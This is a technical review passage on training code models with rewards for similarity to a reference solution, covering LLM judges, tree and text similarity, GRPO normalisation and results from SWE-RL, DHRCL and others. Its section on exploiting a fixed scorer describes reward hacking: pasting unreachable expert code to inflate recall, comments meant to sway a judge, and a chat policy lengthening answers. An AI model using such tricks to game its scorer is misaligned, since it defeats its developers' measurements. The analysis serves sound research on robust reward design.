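Learned code embeddings seem to be rarely used as training rewards. In related work, *Leveraging Reward Models for Guiding Code Review Comment Generation* (2025) trained a model to write review comments, and one version of the reward was semantic similarity to the expected comment. Average similarity rose on the test set, so the model learned what the reward encouraged. But loose paraphrasing does much more harm to a program than to a review comment.

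Embeddings are useful for finding code. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, a report on training general reasoning models at Nvidia, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) used an embedding model to find the files most relevant to a bug report. This works because a file's embedding is close to the bug report's even though the file contains the bug. Such insensitivity to bugs is a disadvantage in a reward, which needs to separate the broken version from the fixed one.

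### Asking a language model to compare patches

For the reward itself, Wang, Lee and colleagues took a different approach and used a language model as a judge. Earlier projects had run each generated patch against tests in its own container, which was slow enough to limit them to about 10,000 training tasks. The Nvidia team wanted a reward that needed no execution. They compared each generated patch p̂ with the human-written patch p* as follows:

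$$r(\hat{p}, p^*) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the text of the two patches is identical} \\ 0 & \text{if } \hat{p} \text{ leaves the original code unchanged} \\ -1 & \text{if } \hat{p} \text{ cannot be parsed} \\ s(\hat{p}, p^*) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The score s comes from Kimi-Dev-72B, a coding model from Moonshot AI. Its prompt contains the issue, the relevant files, the human patch, the generated patch and a yes-or-no question about whether the generated patch resolves the issue. The score is the probability that the model assigns to "yes".

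This differs from comparing embeddings because the prompt states that the generated patch doesn't have to match the human one and tells the judge to use its own knowledge. The human patch serves more as an answer key than as an example of good writing. In the running example, a competent judge should give B close to full marks and C almost none. D's score depends on whether the judge notices that duplicates matter, which the `set` in the reference strongly suggests.

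B scores high because the judge ignores how the expert wrote the function, so it wouldn't penalize ugly code either. That is a problem for anyone who wants human-like code. The prompt doesn't mention names, structure, unnecessary changes or the project's conventions. The only reward for matching the expert's wording is the 1 for an identical patch, and a correct patch earns nearly as much when the judge's confidence is high.

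### Text similarity against the judge

Wang, Lee and colleagues also tested whether the judge was better than text matching. They started from an intermediate 14-billion-parameter model that had not yet been through reinforcement learning on mathematics or code. They trained it to repair bugs with GRPO, sampling eight patches per prompt. Two versions used the judge's score for s, and two used the patches' textual similarity instead. In each pair, one version kept all scores and the other set scores below 0.5 to zero.

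The evaluation used the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. In one setting, the prompt contained the files that needed changes, and in the other, it contained the four files that an automatic search had ranked highest. Each cell shows the share of issues repaired per attempt, averaged over four runs, followed in brackets by the share repaired at least once in four attempts.

| Reward | Scores below 0.5 | Correct files given | Top four files from search |
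|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 41.7% (55.8%) | 38.8% (54.4%) |
| Text similarity | kept | 42.6% (57.0%) | 41.2% (54.0%) |
| Text similarity | set to zero | 42.8% (58.0%) | 41.6% (55.2%) |
| Kimi-Dev-72B score | kept | 43.0% (58.6%) | 42.3% (56.4%) |
| Kimi-Dev-72B score | set to zero | 42.9% (57.0%) | 42.1% (56.8%) |

All four rewards raised the average repair rate, by 0.9 to 1.3 points with the correct files and by 2.4 to 3.5 points with the searched files. The judge did slightly better than text similarity in both settings. With all scores kept, it led by 0.4 points with the correct files, or two issues out of 500, and by 1.1 points with the searched files.

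Setting low scores to zero slightly helped text similarity (by 0.2 and 0.4 points) and hurt the judge's score (by 0.1 and 0.2). Wang, Lee and colleagues conclude that text similarity below 0.5 is mostly noise, whereas a low score from the judge is still informative. This is plausible because text similarity can be low for a correct patch like B. But the differences amount to two issues at most, and they are not consistent. With the searched files, zeroing the judge's low scores raised the share of issues repaired at least once from 56.4% to 56.8%.

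With the judge's score still as the reward, raising the maximum prompt length in training from 24,000 to 32,000 tokens increased the repair rate with the correct files from 43.0% to 44.1%. This gain was larger than any difference between the rewards in the same setting. The results suggest that training a model by comparing its patches with human ones can help it fix somewhat more bugs without running tests during training, and that a judge may be a slightly better way to make the comparison.

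The repair rate depends on hidden tests, so the experiment measured only correctness. Wang, Lee and colleagues did not report whether the patches became easier to read, closer in size to human patches or more acceptable to maintainers. A model trained on text similarity might have written more human-like patches while fixing slightly fewer bugs, and this experiment would not have detected the closer resemblance.

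### Exploiting a fixed scorer

A learned scorer can be accurate on ordinary programs and still be a poor target for training. Reinforcement learning makes highly scored outputs more common, including any that the scorer overrates. As the policy changes, it also produces programs unlike those the scorer was tested on. Reward hacking, as Laidlaw and colleagues define it, arises in this way.

CodeBERTScore shares an obvious weakness of this type with sub-tree matching. Recall depends on the best match for each reference token, so adding code rarely lowers it and often raises it. One example is the version of C with the expert's line pasted in where it never runs. If identical tokens again match at 1 and any other best match is 0.8, this version has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.90 and an F<sub>3</sub> of 0.99, which is higher than D's score.

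The judge, Kimi-Dev-72B, receives the whole patch, including comments, so a comment claiming that the patch handles every case might raise the probability of "yes". Removing comments before scoring would prevent this, but misleading names would remain.

At another stage of their project, Wang, Lee and colleagues trained a model on general chat responses and saw it exploit a learned scorer. With a reward model of 7 billion parameters, the policy raised its reward mainly by writing longer answers. Answer length was much more stable with a reward model of 72 billion parameters. With the smaller reward model, training stayed stable for 350 steps when the team used only a KL penalty, and for 950 when they also changed how the loss was averaged and limited extreme rewards. These results are for chat, but there's no obvious reason the same problem couldn't occur with code.

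A policy doesn't always learn to exploit its scorer within a normal amount of training. In the patch experiment, the judge stayed fixed and repair rates on independent tests still rose. *CodeScaler* (2026) reports a stronger result for a learned reward model that scores code without running it. Training on this model's scores consistently beat training on test results, and with 44,000 problems and no test cases it improved the base model by 14.64 points. Such gains would be hard to explain if the policy had mostly been learning to fool the scorer. But they are gains in correctness, and a policy could keep them while exploiting how a scorer judges style.

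One remedy is to retrain the scorer on the policy's latest outputs, as Damani and colleagues do with their discriminator. This can correct the scorer's errors as they appear, but it also means the reward keeps changing during training.

Using several scorers helps only if they make different mistakes. Averaging the text and tree measures from the running example would still rank D above B, because nearly all of them rank D higher on their own. Combining a text measure with a judge is more promising, since the judge can recognise B as correct and a comment's persuasiveness doesn't affect the text measure.

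The other common remedy is a gated reward, which counts the learned score only if the code passes the tests. Masud and colleagues describe one example, Posterior-GRPO, which rewards good reasoning only when the resulting program runs successfully. Gating doesn't help with C or D when the tests are weak, and it requires running the tests, which the Nvidia team introduced its judge to avoid.

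## Combining similarity with correctness in the training objective

Four common ways to use a similarity score in training are gating, training on similarity alone, adding similarity to the test reward, and changing its weight during training. The choice affects whether a wrong program that looks like the expert's can receive a higher reward than a correct program that doesn't. Depending on the choice, GRPO's normalisation can also make the weight on similarity almost irrelevant.

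### Four formulas

Let T(y) be the test reward of a program y and S(y) its similarity to the reference solution, both between 0 and 1. The simplest option is to replace the test reward:

$$r(y) = S(y)$$

Masud and colleagues give SWE-RL as an example of replacing tests with similarity. It trains models to fix issues in existing projects and uses a rule-based similarity score instead of running tests. The Nvidia team's patch reward also replaces tests, and a judge supplies most of its scores. Replacing tests avoids the computation needed to run them, but then nothing in the reward depends on whether the program works. Under tree edit similarity, D (the program that fails to handle duplicates) always earns more than B (the correct loop).

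Adding similarity with a weight w keeps the tests in the reward:

$$r(y) = T(y) + w\,S(y)$$

PPOCoder uses a fixed sum of this kind. *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards* (Aghadavoodi Jolfaei, Maninger and colleagues, 2026) also uses one, adding up test results, data-flow match, a syntax check, warnings from an automatic code checker and a KL term, each with its own weight. Its 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from 46.0% to 65.3% on MBPP, a set of short Python problems. The paper does not report a run without the data-flow term, so that term's contribution is unknown.

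A gated reward counts similarity only when the program passes every test. It comes in two versions that are easy to confuse:

$$r(y) = \mathbb{1}[T(y)=1]\;S(y) \qquad\text{or}\qquad r(y) = T(y) + w\,\mathbb{1}[T(y)=1]\;S(y)$$

The symbol 𝟙 is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Damani and colleagues use the product on the left but replace S with a score based on their discriminator's output. *ReCode* (2025), a later version of the Posterior-GRPO paper, adds a gated bonus like the one on the right, but the bonus rewards good reasoning rather than similarity. It argues that with plain addition, the policy can raise the learned score without writing more correct programs.

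An unusual but correct program with a similarity of 0 still gets a reward of 1 if similarity is added as a bonus, but if correctness is multiplied by similarity, it gets the same reward as a failing program.

The last option is to let the weight depend on the training step t:

$$r_t(y) = T(y) + w(t)\,S(y)$$

*Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) gradually increases the weight of a second reward during training. For code, increasing the weight of the similarity reward would teach the model to solve problems first and to write like the expert later. Decreasing it would use the expert's code as early guidance on problems that the model can't yet solve, then base the reward mainly on passing tests.

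### When wrong code outranks right code

Under an additive reward, a wrong program earns more than a right one when

$$T_{\text{wrong}} + w\,S_{\text{wrong}} > T_{\text{right}} + w\,S_{\text{right}}$$

If the wrong program is also less similar to the reference, this can't happen. Otherwise, rearranging gives

$$w > \frac{T_{\text{right}} - T_{\text{wrong}}}{S_{\text{wrong}} - S_{\text{right}}}$$

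The weight therefore has to stay below the right program's lead on tests divided by the wrong program's lead on similarity.

Suppose a wrong program has a similarity of 0.95 and a right one has 0.40. With pass/fail tests, the right program leads by 1 on tests, so it earns the higher reward as long as the similarity weight w is below 1/0.55, or 1.82. Few developers would choose a weight that high. But if the test reward is the fraction of tests passed and the wrong program passes 90% of them, the right program leads by only 0.1, and w has to be below 0.1/0.55, or 0.18.

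Partial credit makes an additive similarity reward much riskier. Similarity never exceeds 1, so with pass/fail tests, any weight below 1 ensures that a correct program scores higher than a wrong one. With partial credit, a wrong program may fail only one of n tests, so the weight must be below 1/n to ensure this. For a problem with 20 tests, that limit is 0.05.

The running example shows the same effect. With [5, 5, 3] added as a fourth test, D fails that test and passes the other three. D's tree edit similarity is 0.89 and B's is 0.27, so B scores higher than D only if w is below 1.61 with pass/fail scoring, or below 0.40 with partial credit. With only the three original tests, D passes them all, so any positive w ranks D above B, with or without a gate.

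Masud and colleagues advise against weighted sums in which a proxy score can make up for failed tests, and suggest gating or filtering instead. They also report that fixed weighted sums are common in this literature and that few papers say how they put the scores on a comparable scale. If the scales aren't comparable, a score that varies from program to program can easily dominate a test reward that is nearly always 0.

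A gated bonus can be combined with partial credit without this risk. Whatever the bonus's weight, a program that fails any test earns less than 1, and one that passes them all earns at least 1. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) gets a similar separation for scores from a learned reward model by rescaling them separately for the answers that a rule-based checker accepts and those it rejects. Applied to similarity, this method would still rank failing programs against one another, but would keep their scores in a different range from those of passing programs.

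### DHRCL's three stages

DHRCL, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, combines addition with stages. It has four rewards: the share of the code that is syntactically valid, whether the program runs without errors, the fraction of tests passed, and tree edit similarity to the reference. The reward in each stage is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Syntax:}\quad & r = r_{\text{pass}} + r_{\text{syntax}} + \alpha_{\text{syntax}}\,(r_{\text{exec}} + r_{\text{AST}})\\
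\text{Execution:}\quad & r = r_{\text{pass}} + r_{\text{exec}} + \alpha_{\text{exec}}\,(r_{\text{syntax}} + r_{\text{AST}})\\
\text{Pass and Structural:}\quad & r = r_{\text{pass}} + r_{\text{AST}} + \alpha_{\text{pass}}\,(r_{\text{syntax}} + r_{\text{exec}})
\end{aligned}
$$

Each α is the current batch's average for the reward named in its subscript. For example, if the programs in a batch average a syntax reward of 0.6, similarity gets a weight of 0.6 in the Syntax stage.

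Training moves to the next stage when the current stage's main score stops improving. Every two training iterations, the procedure measures this score on held-out problems and fits a line to the last eight measurements. If the line has no statistically significant upward slope twice in a row, training returns to the stage's best checkpoint and continues with the next formula.

In the final stage, pass rate and similarity have equal weight. The wrong program from the earlier example scores 0.90 + 0.95 = 1.85, and the right one scores 1 + 0.40 = 1.40. The α terms don't change the gap if both programs parse and run. If the wrong program fails its last test by crashing, it loses the execution term, and the right program scores higher when the batch's average pass rate is above 0.45. D doesn't crash on [5, 5, 3], and it scores 0.75 + 0.89 = 1.64, compared with 1.27 for B.

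Wang and colleagues describe similarity as a weak, auxiliary signal, but a weight of 1 is over five times the limit of 0.18. The earlier stages don't keep the weight low either. Before training, 88% of Qwen3-8B's benchmark programs had valid syntax and 75% ran without errors. If the rates were about the same on the training problems, similarity's weight was almost 0.9 from the start and at least about 0.75 in the Execution stage. DHRCL's stages therefore mainly change the emphasis on syntax and execution, and do little to phase in similarity.

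Wang and colleagues choose the final checkpoint by the share of held-out problems solved, and use similarity only to break ties. This safeguard would stop them from releasing a model that had become much worse at solving problems, but it doesn't correct the ranking of individual programs during training. How often that ranking is wrong depends on how many near-copies with small bugs the policy produces.

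### What GRPO does to the weight

The limits on w concern the order of two rewards. GRPO trains on advantages instead, and its normalisation can change how much similarity matters.

Suppose every program in a group passes. Each reward is then 1 + wS<sub>i</sub>, the mean is 1 + wS̄ (where S̄ is the group's average similarity), and the standard deviation is wσ<sub>S</sub> (where σ<sub>S</sub> is the standard deviation of the similarities). The advantage is

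$$A_i = \frac{(1 + wS_i) - (1 + w\bar S)}{w\,\sigma_S} = \frac{S_i - \bar S}{\sigma_S}$$

The weight cancels, so a weight of 0.001 gives the same advantages as a weight of 1, and similarity alone decides the update. With the three weak tests and tree edit similarity, A gets +1.16, B gets −1.07, C gets −0.92 and D gets +0.82. Training on tests alone would have given all four programs an advantage of zero. With similarity added, the policy learns to write more code like D, which has a bug, and less like B, which is correct. B gets a slightly larger penalty than C, the lookup table. Both kinds of gated reward give the same advantages, since all four programs pass.

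Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, derive this result for mathematical reasoning. They reward answers for agreeing with the group's majority, plus a bonus for certain features of the reasoning. The bonus can change the reward by at most 0.05, while agreeing and disagreeing answers are at least 1.95 apart. It looks negligible, but in a group where every answer agrees, it determines the whole advantage. Their formula includes the small constant ε that implementations add to the denominator:

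$$A_i = \frac{b_i - \bar b}{s_b + \epsilon/\lambda}$$

Here b is the bonus before weighting, s<sub>b</sub> is its standard deviation and λ is its weight. With ε at 0.000001, as in their experiments, the weight on similarity in the running example would have to fall to about 0.000003 to halve the advantages.

The same cancellation happens when every program fails under pass/fail scoring. An additive reward is then wS<sub>i</sub>, so the policy learns to write the wrong programs that look most like the reference. In a group of two copies of C and two of D, where both programs fail the fourth test, each D gets +1 and each C gets −1. A gated reward is 0 for all four, so the policy learns nothing from the group.

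It isn't obvious which is better. D needs only a call to `set` to be correct, and a policy that writes D often may be more likely to try adding it. On problems the policy never solves, the similarity reward may be the only signal it can learn from. But the policy could also settle on incorrect code that resembles a correct solution, and the test reward can't correct this until at least one sample passes.

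Groups like these are common. Wang and colleagues found that, averaged over training, the eight rewards in a group were nearly identical (standard deviation below 0.01) in 66% of groups when the reward was pass/fail and 43% when it was the fraction of tests passed. Adding similarity with even a tiny weight could therefore determine the update for well over a third of the training problems, and perhaps most of them.

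This makes it harder to interpret an improvement from adding similarity, because part of the gain could come from having any differences to learn from. As a control, Gwak and Ritter suggest computing the bonuses as usual, then shuffling them at random among the answers that qualify. For code, this would mean shuffling the similarity scores among the passing programs in each group. The advantages would keep the same sizes but would no longer favour human-like code.

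### Groups with both passing and failing programs

When some programs pass and others fail, the test reward also contributes to the standard deviation, so the weight no longer cancels. The table shows the four programs' advantages with the fourth test included, using pass/fail scoring and tree edit similarity.

| Reward | A, correct | B, correct | C, wrong | D, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
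| Tests + 0.1 × similarity | +1.07 | +0.93 | −1.05 | −0.94 |
| Tests + similarity | +1.44 | +0.25 | −1.31 | −0.38 |
| Gated, product | +1.67 | −0.12 | −0.78 | −0.78 |
| Gated, bonus with weight 1 | +1.38 | +0.53 | −0.95 | −0.95 |

When similarity has a weight of 0.1, the reward depends almost entirely on the tests. At a weight of 1, B keeps only a quarter of its original advantage.

The product form penalizes B. B's reward of 0.27 is higher than either wrong program's but below the group's average of 0.32, so training makes the correct loop less likely. Gating alone guarantees that wrong code can't outrank correct code, but not that correct code gets a positive advantage. In a mixed group, a fixed bonus for passing, as in the last row, makes it much less likely that correct code is penalized.

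Additive rewards can penalize correct code too, and *GDEPO* (2026) proves that this is possible whenever other rewards are added to one for correctness. With pass/fail tests, if a share p of the group passes, a correct program with below-average similarity S<sub>i</sub> gets a negative advantage when

$$w > \frac{1 - p}{\bar S - S_i}$$

For B in this group, the limit is 0.5/0.35, or 1.43, which is lower than the 1.61 at which D overtakes it. If seven programs out of eight passed and the similarities had the same average, the limit would be 0.36. The limit shrinks to zero as the pass rate approaches 100%. A fixed weight therefore gives similarity more influence as the policy improves, even if the developer intended that influence to stay small. For the same reason, under GRPO, slowly raising w(t) from zero doesn't phase similarity in gradually on problems that the policy already solves every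 time, because similarity has its full effect on them as soon as the weight is above zero.

PPOCoder and Aghadavoodi Jolfaei et al. avoid this problem because they use Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm that estimates the expected reward with a second model instead of a group average. PPO implementations often normalise advantages too, but typically over a whole batch, so a small weight stays small relative to the test reward. DHRCL normalises rewards within each group, so the cancellation applies to it.

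### Leaving out the standard deviation

One way to make the weight matter again is to subtract the mean and skip the division:

$$A_i = r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)$$

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposed this variant, known as Dr. GRPO, for a different reason: dividing by the standard deviation gives some questions more influence than others. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, with pass/fail rewards, the easiest and hardest questions get the extra influence.

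In a group where every program passes, the advantage becomes w(S<sub>i</sub> − S̄). At a weight of 0.1, A gets +0.038, B −0.035, C −0.030 and D +0.027. In the mixed group with the fourth test, the advantages at the same weight are about +0.5 for the correct programs and −0.5 for the wrong ones. Similarity then acts as a mild tie-breaker, which is probably what someone who chose 0.1 intended. The low weight doesn't change which programs similarity favours, though. B still gets a lower advantage than D when both pass, and when every program fails, an additive reward still favours wrong code that resembles the reference, though less strongly. A gated reward still gives no signal when every program fails.

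The division also magnifies trivial differences between programs, as with the whole-file scores of 0.98 and 0.99. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes this problem in a model trained to recommend items, where the reward was the share of people who had named the item. In the worst case, one vote out of 40 could produce the same advantage as a unanimous choice. One training run diverged after about 850 steps, but another, with a control on answer length, was stable. A possible compromise is to divide by the standard deviation over the whole batch, which keeps a small difference within one group small relative to differences in other groups.

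However, a small reward may have too little effect without the division. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to call software tools. It received a reward from −3 to 3 for making the right calls and a reward of 0 or 1 for using the required format. With standard GRPO, which includes the division, 76% of outputs had the correct format. Without the division, the average over five runs was 0%, although accuracy was almost the same (29.3% compared with 30.2%). The format reward was probably too small next to the other one, and a lightly weighted similarity reward could fail in the same way.

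### Normalising each reward separately

Liu and colleagues' own solution is to normalise each reward within the group before adding them. For tests and similarity, this gives

$$A_i = \frac{T_i - \bar T}{\sigma_T} + w\,\frac{S_i - \bar S}{\sigma_S}$$

Normalising again over the whole batch then keeps the scale stable. If every program passes, the first term is zero and the second keeps its weight, so w = 0.1 means a tenth of the usual advantage. Liu and colleagues developed the method because ordinary GRPO loses information. In a group of two, for instance, an answer that beats the other on two rewards gets the same advantage as an answer that beats it on one.

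This method has a drawback for similarity rewards in mixed groups, because it stretches the similarity scores to the same spread as the test results, however close together they were. In the group with the fourth test and a weight of 1, B would get −0.07 before the batch step, compared with +0.25 when GRPO normalises the sum. The weight matters again, but it probably has to be well below 1.

The method did better than GRPO overall in Liu and colleagues' experiments on tool use, mathematics and code. The code experiment rewarded passing tests, staying within a length limit and avoiding crashes, not similarity. *What Broke & Why* (2026) tried four versions of the method on a gated reward with five components and concluded that it was wrong for that setting.

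Liu and colleagues also tested whether changing a reward's weight has the effect developers expect. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with one reward for correct answers and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. Under GRPO, cutting the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME, a set of competition problems, by less than half a percentage point. Only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference. They attribute this to short answers being much easier to write than correct ones. The cancellation of the weight may have contributed under GRPO, but it can't be the whole explanation, because their own method showed much the same pattern.

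Gating the length reward on correctness, so that only correct answers could earn it, had a larger effect. Under GRPO, accuracy on AIME rose from 50.2% to 53.3%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 2.1% to 29.2%. With separate normalisation, accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7% and overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%. Gating similarity might similarly produce more correct programs but less resemblance to human code on hard problems, though similarity is harder to satisfy than a length limit. Damani and colleagues directly compare adding and multiplying rewards for human-like code.

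### How a KL penalty differs

A KL penalty also restrains the policy, and developers can use it together with a similarity reward. To see how the two differ, it helps to work out which policy each would produce if training could run to a perfect optimum. The objective with a KL penalty is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

A standard result gives the best policy as

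$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof is short. Substituting this formula turns the objective into β log Z(x) − β D<sub>KL</sub>(π ‖ π*). The first part doesn't depend on the policy, and the second is largest, at zero, when π equals π*.

The optimal policy is therefore the earlier model with its probabilities reweighted by reward. If two programs earn the same reward, their relative frequency doesn't change. Suppose the earlier model writes B four times as often as A. Both pass the tests, so with the test reward alone the optimal policy also writes B four times as often. The KL penalty doesn't favor the expert's version, or readable code in general, any more than the earlier model did.

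The penalty preserves the earlier model's good and bad habits. If that model wrote one lookup table for every thousand correct programs, the optimal policy does too, as long as both pass the tests. The same is true if the problem was so hard that the earlier model wrote ten lookup tables for every correct program.

Adding similarity to the reward changes the ratios. The optimal policy becomes

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \left[\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{w\,S(y)}{\beta}\right)\right]\exp\!\left(\frac{T(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

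The part in square brackets works like a new starting policy that already favours the reference solution before the tests have any effect. A KL penalty alone keeps the policy close to the full range of code an earlier model would write, and adding the similarity reward pulls it towards the reference solution in particular.

A large similarity weight and a single reference can remove most of the variety that a KL penalty would preserve. With β at 0.04, as in *DeepSeekMath*, and w at 0.1, the difference of 0.73 between A's and B's tree edit similarities multiplies A's frequency relative to B's by exp(0.073/0.04), or about 6. The policy would then write A about one and a half times as often as B, instead of a quarter as often. With w at 1, the factor is about 84 million, and the policy would almost never write B.

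Real training stops well short of this optimum, and GRPO's normalisation changes the objective from group to group. GRPO applies the KL penalty outside the advantage, so dividing by the standard deviation doesn't affect β. When every program in a group passes, that division cancels w, so lowering w doesn't reduce the weight of similarity relative to staying close to the earlier model. Raising β does, but it also weakens what the policy learns from the tests.

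A similarity reward needs a reference solution, whereas a KL penalty needs only the earlier model's probabilities and so works on any prompt, including one that no expert has answered. However, a similarity reward can teach habits that the earlier model rarely showed. Damani and colleagues use both, with a KL penalty alongside their gated reward. Wang and colleagues use reference solutions without a KL penalty. Those solutions come from KodCode, a synthetic dataset, so DHRCL pulls the policy towards verified code that a person did not necessarily write.

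## Results of training against one reference solution

Several experiments suggest that rewarding similarity to one reference solution can help a model pass more tests, sometimes even when training never runs the code. However, the gains that clearly come from similarity are small and vary between models. The experiments measured test results, edit size or similarity, and none measured how easy the code is to maintain.

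### Similarity in place of tests

Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of these experiments, *SWE-RL*. They trained a model to fix software issues by comparing its patches with the ones developers had merged, and ran no code during training. They collected GitHub activity from January 2015 to August 2024 and cloned 4.6 million repositories, excluding those that SWE-bench uses. After filtering out bots, empty changes and trivial version updates, they had about 11 million pull requests. For reinforcement learning, they selected pull requests linked to an issue asking for a bug fix.

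The prompt contains the issue and the full text of the relevant files, including some that the developer did not change. Without these extra files, the model had learned to edit every file in the prompt. An answer in the wrong format gets a reward of −1, and any other answer gets the difflib similarity ratio between its patch and the developer's. The team trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct for 1,600 steps of GRPO, with 32 issues per step and 16 answers per issue.

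They then tested repair on its own, on the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. The prompt included the files that needed changes, and a patch counted as working if it passed the benchmark's tests.

| Model | Correct format | Issues repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, one answer | 12.2% | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, majority vote of 20 answers | 44.6% | 16.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, one answer | 96.2% | 29.6% |
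| SWE-RL, one answer | 95.6% | 34.8% |

Much of the gain over the original Llama model probably comes from learning the format, so the jump from 5.4% to 34.8% is a poor measure of what the model learned from human patches. Only 61 of Llama's 500 single answers had the correct format, but 27 of those 61 (44%) worked. Of SWE-RL's correctly formatted answers, 36% worked. Llama may have managed the format mostly on easier issues, so the lower rate doesn't show that training made the model worse at repair. When the Nvidia team later used text similarity on a model that already repaired 41.7% of issues, the gain was only about one point.

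The comparison with supervised fine-tuning is fairer, because both trained models nearly always got the format right. SWE-RL repaired 26 more issues, a difference of 5.2 percentage points. Both models used the same pull requests, but the fine-tuned one learned from reasoning and edits that Llama wrote and the team filtered against the developers' patches. Its training data also included general coding and chat examples. The result therefore doesn't show whether a similarity reward works better than direct imitation of human patches.

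Wei and colleagues also trained a version that earned a reward of 1 for a patch identical to the developer's and 0 for any other patch in the correct format. Its average reward was still about zero at the end of training. They explain that real patches are very diverse, so an exact match is rare even when the model is approaching a correct fix. Under GRPO, the policy learns nothing about repair from a group of correctly formatted answers that all earn 0.

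This version learned the format about as well as the main one, because wrong formats still earned −1, but it repaired fewer issues. This is probably the paper's best evidence that partial credit for similarity taught the model something beyond the format.

Training on patches doesn't seem to have harmed the model's other skills. Its score on HumanEval+, a set of short programming problems, rose from 76.2% to 79.9%, while the fine-tuned model's score fell to 73.2%. On the MATH benchmark, its score rose from 63.2% to 73.7%, but much of that gain came from how the answers were formatted. The original model scored 70.9% when the graders also accepted a second way of marking the answer.

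### The 41.0% result

SWE-RL's better-known result, repairing 41.0% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, involved running code. The model had to find the relevant files itself. It wrote 500 patches for each issue, along with tests meant to reproduce the bug, and the system ran up to 30 of these tests to choose one patch to submit. It repaired 33.6% of the issues with 20 patches per issue and 40.0% with 160. At the time, 41.0% was the best reported result for a model with fewer than 100 billion parameters, and it was slightly above the 38.8% that GPT-4o achieved with a similar system.

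In February 2026, OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified was no longer a useful measure of coding ability, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. In an audit, OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. The research organisation Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026, on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

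These flaws make the 41.0% hard to interpret on its own. Comparing 34.8% with 29.6% should be more reliable, since both models started from the same Llama model and were evaluated on the same tests.

### Easy and hard training problems

Similarity may be a better substitute for tests on some problems than on others. Ouyang and colleagues compared rewards used one at a time on two diffusion language models, DiffuCoder and Dream-Coder 7B. A diffusion model starts with a fully masked program and fills it in over many steps, instead of writing from left to right. The training problems were grouped as easy, medium or hard by how often an existing model had solved them. In the evaluation, a problem counted as solved only if all three sampled programs passed every test.

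The table shows the percentage of problems solved on three benchmarks, of which LiveCodeBench is the hardest. The DiffuCoder results are for training on the hard subset. The format reward only checks whether the output contains code that a script can extract.

| Model | Training reward | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffuCoder | Tests | 53.9 | 60.8 | 14.9 |
| DiffuCoder | Format | 65.2 | 57.7 | 14.0 |
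| DiffuCoder | Static checking (Pylint) | 67.1 | 61.7 | 15.5 |
| DiffuCoder | Similarity | 65.7 | 60.2 | 13.8 |
| Dream-Coder | Tests | 69.1 | 61.9 | 3.6 |
| Dream-Coder | Format | 68.3 | 60.9 | 8.1 |
| Dream-Coder | Static checking (Pylint) | 70.9 | 61.8 | 4.0 |
| Dream-Coder | Similarity | 70.3 | 62.5 | 7.5 |

When DiffuCoder was trained on hard problems, the static-checking reward beat the similarity reward on all three benchmarks. When it was trained on easy problems, similarity gave the best HumanEval result of any single reward, at 63.2%. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that similarity is more useful on easier problems and static checking is more reliable on harder ones. Mixed rewards did best on the medium subset.

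The similarity reward scored higher with hard problems (65.7%) than with easy ones (63.2%), so easy problems aren't necessarily the best place to use it. The Dream-Coder results also complicate the conclusion, because similarity beat static checking on both MBPP and LiveCodeBench.

DiffuCoder scored 65.2% on HumanEval when trained with the format reward, which uses no reference solution. That is only half a point below its score with the similarity reward. The similarity reward's large lead over the test reward on HumanEval may therefore have little to do with resembling the reference, and may mostly reflect how little DiffuCoder learned from a test reward that was nearly always zero. Each result comes from a single training run, so differences of a point or two could be noise.

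### Similarity alongside tests

PPOCoder, from 2023, was an early attempt to combine rewards for similarity to a reference solution with feedback from running the code, and is now mainly of historical interest. In its code completion experiment, training made the generated programs much more likely to compile but barely more similar to the original code, so the compiler's feedback was probably responsible for most of the improvement.

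DHRCL measures the effect of rewarding similarity more directly. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with and without the syntax-tree reward, keeping the other rewards, the staged training and the amount of computation the same. With the syntax-tree reward, the average share of problems solved per attempt across six benchmarks rose from 49.7% to 50.3%, and average tree similarity rose from 0.62 to 0.68.

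The gain in problems solved is small but probably real. Scores rose on all six benchmarks, by 0.3 to 0.8 points, and the averages varied by only about 0.2 points between training runs. The staging mattered more than the similarity reward. When Wang and colleagues added up all four rewards from the start, the model solved 49.1% of problems, fewer than the staged version without the similarity reward.

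It's also unclear whether resembling the reference caused the gain. Adding the syntax-tree reward reduced the share of groups with nearly identical rewards from 26% to 20%, which gave the policy more groups to learn from. Shuffling the bonuses, a control that Gwak and Ritter suggest, could separate these two explanations.

Even without a reward for it, tree similarity rose from 0.55 before training to 0.58 after training on tests alone and 0.62 after adding the syntax and execution rewards. About half of the total increase therefore came from the other rewards. The averages include only programs that passed, so part of the increase could also come from a change in which problems they cover.

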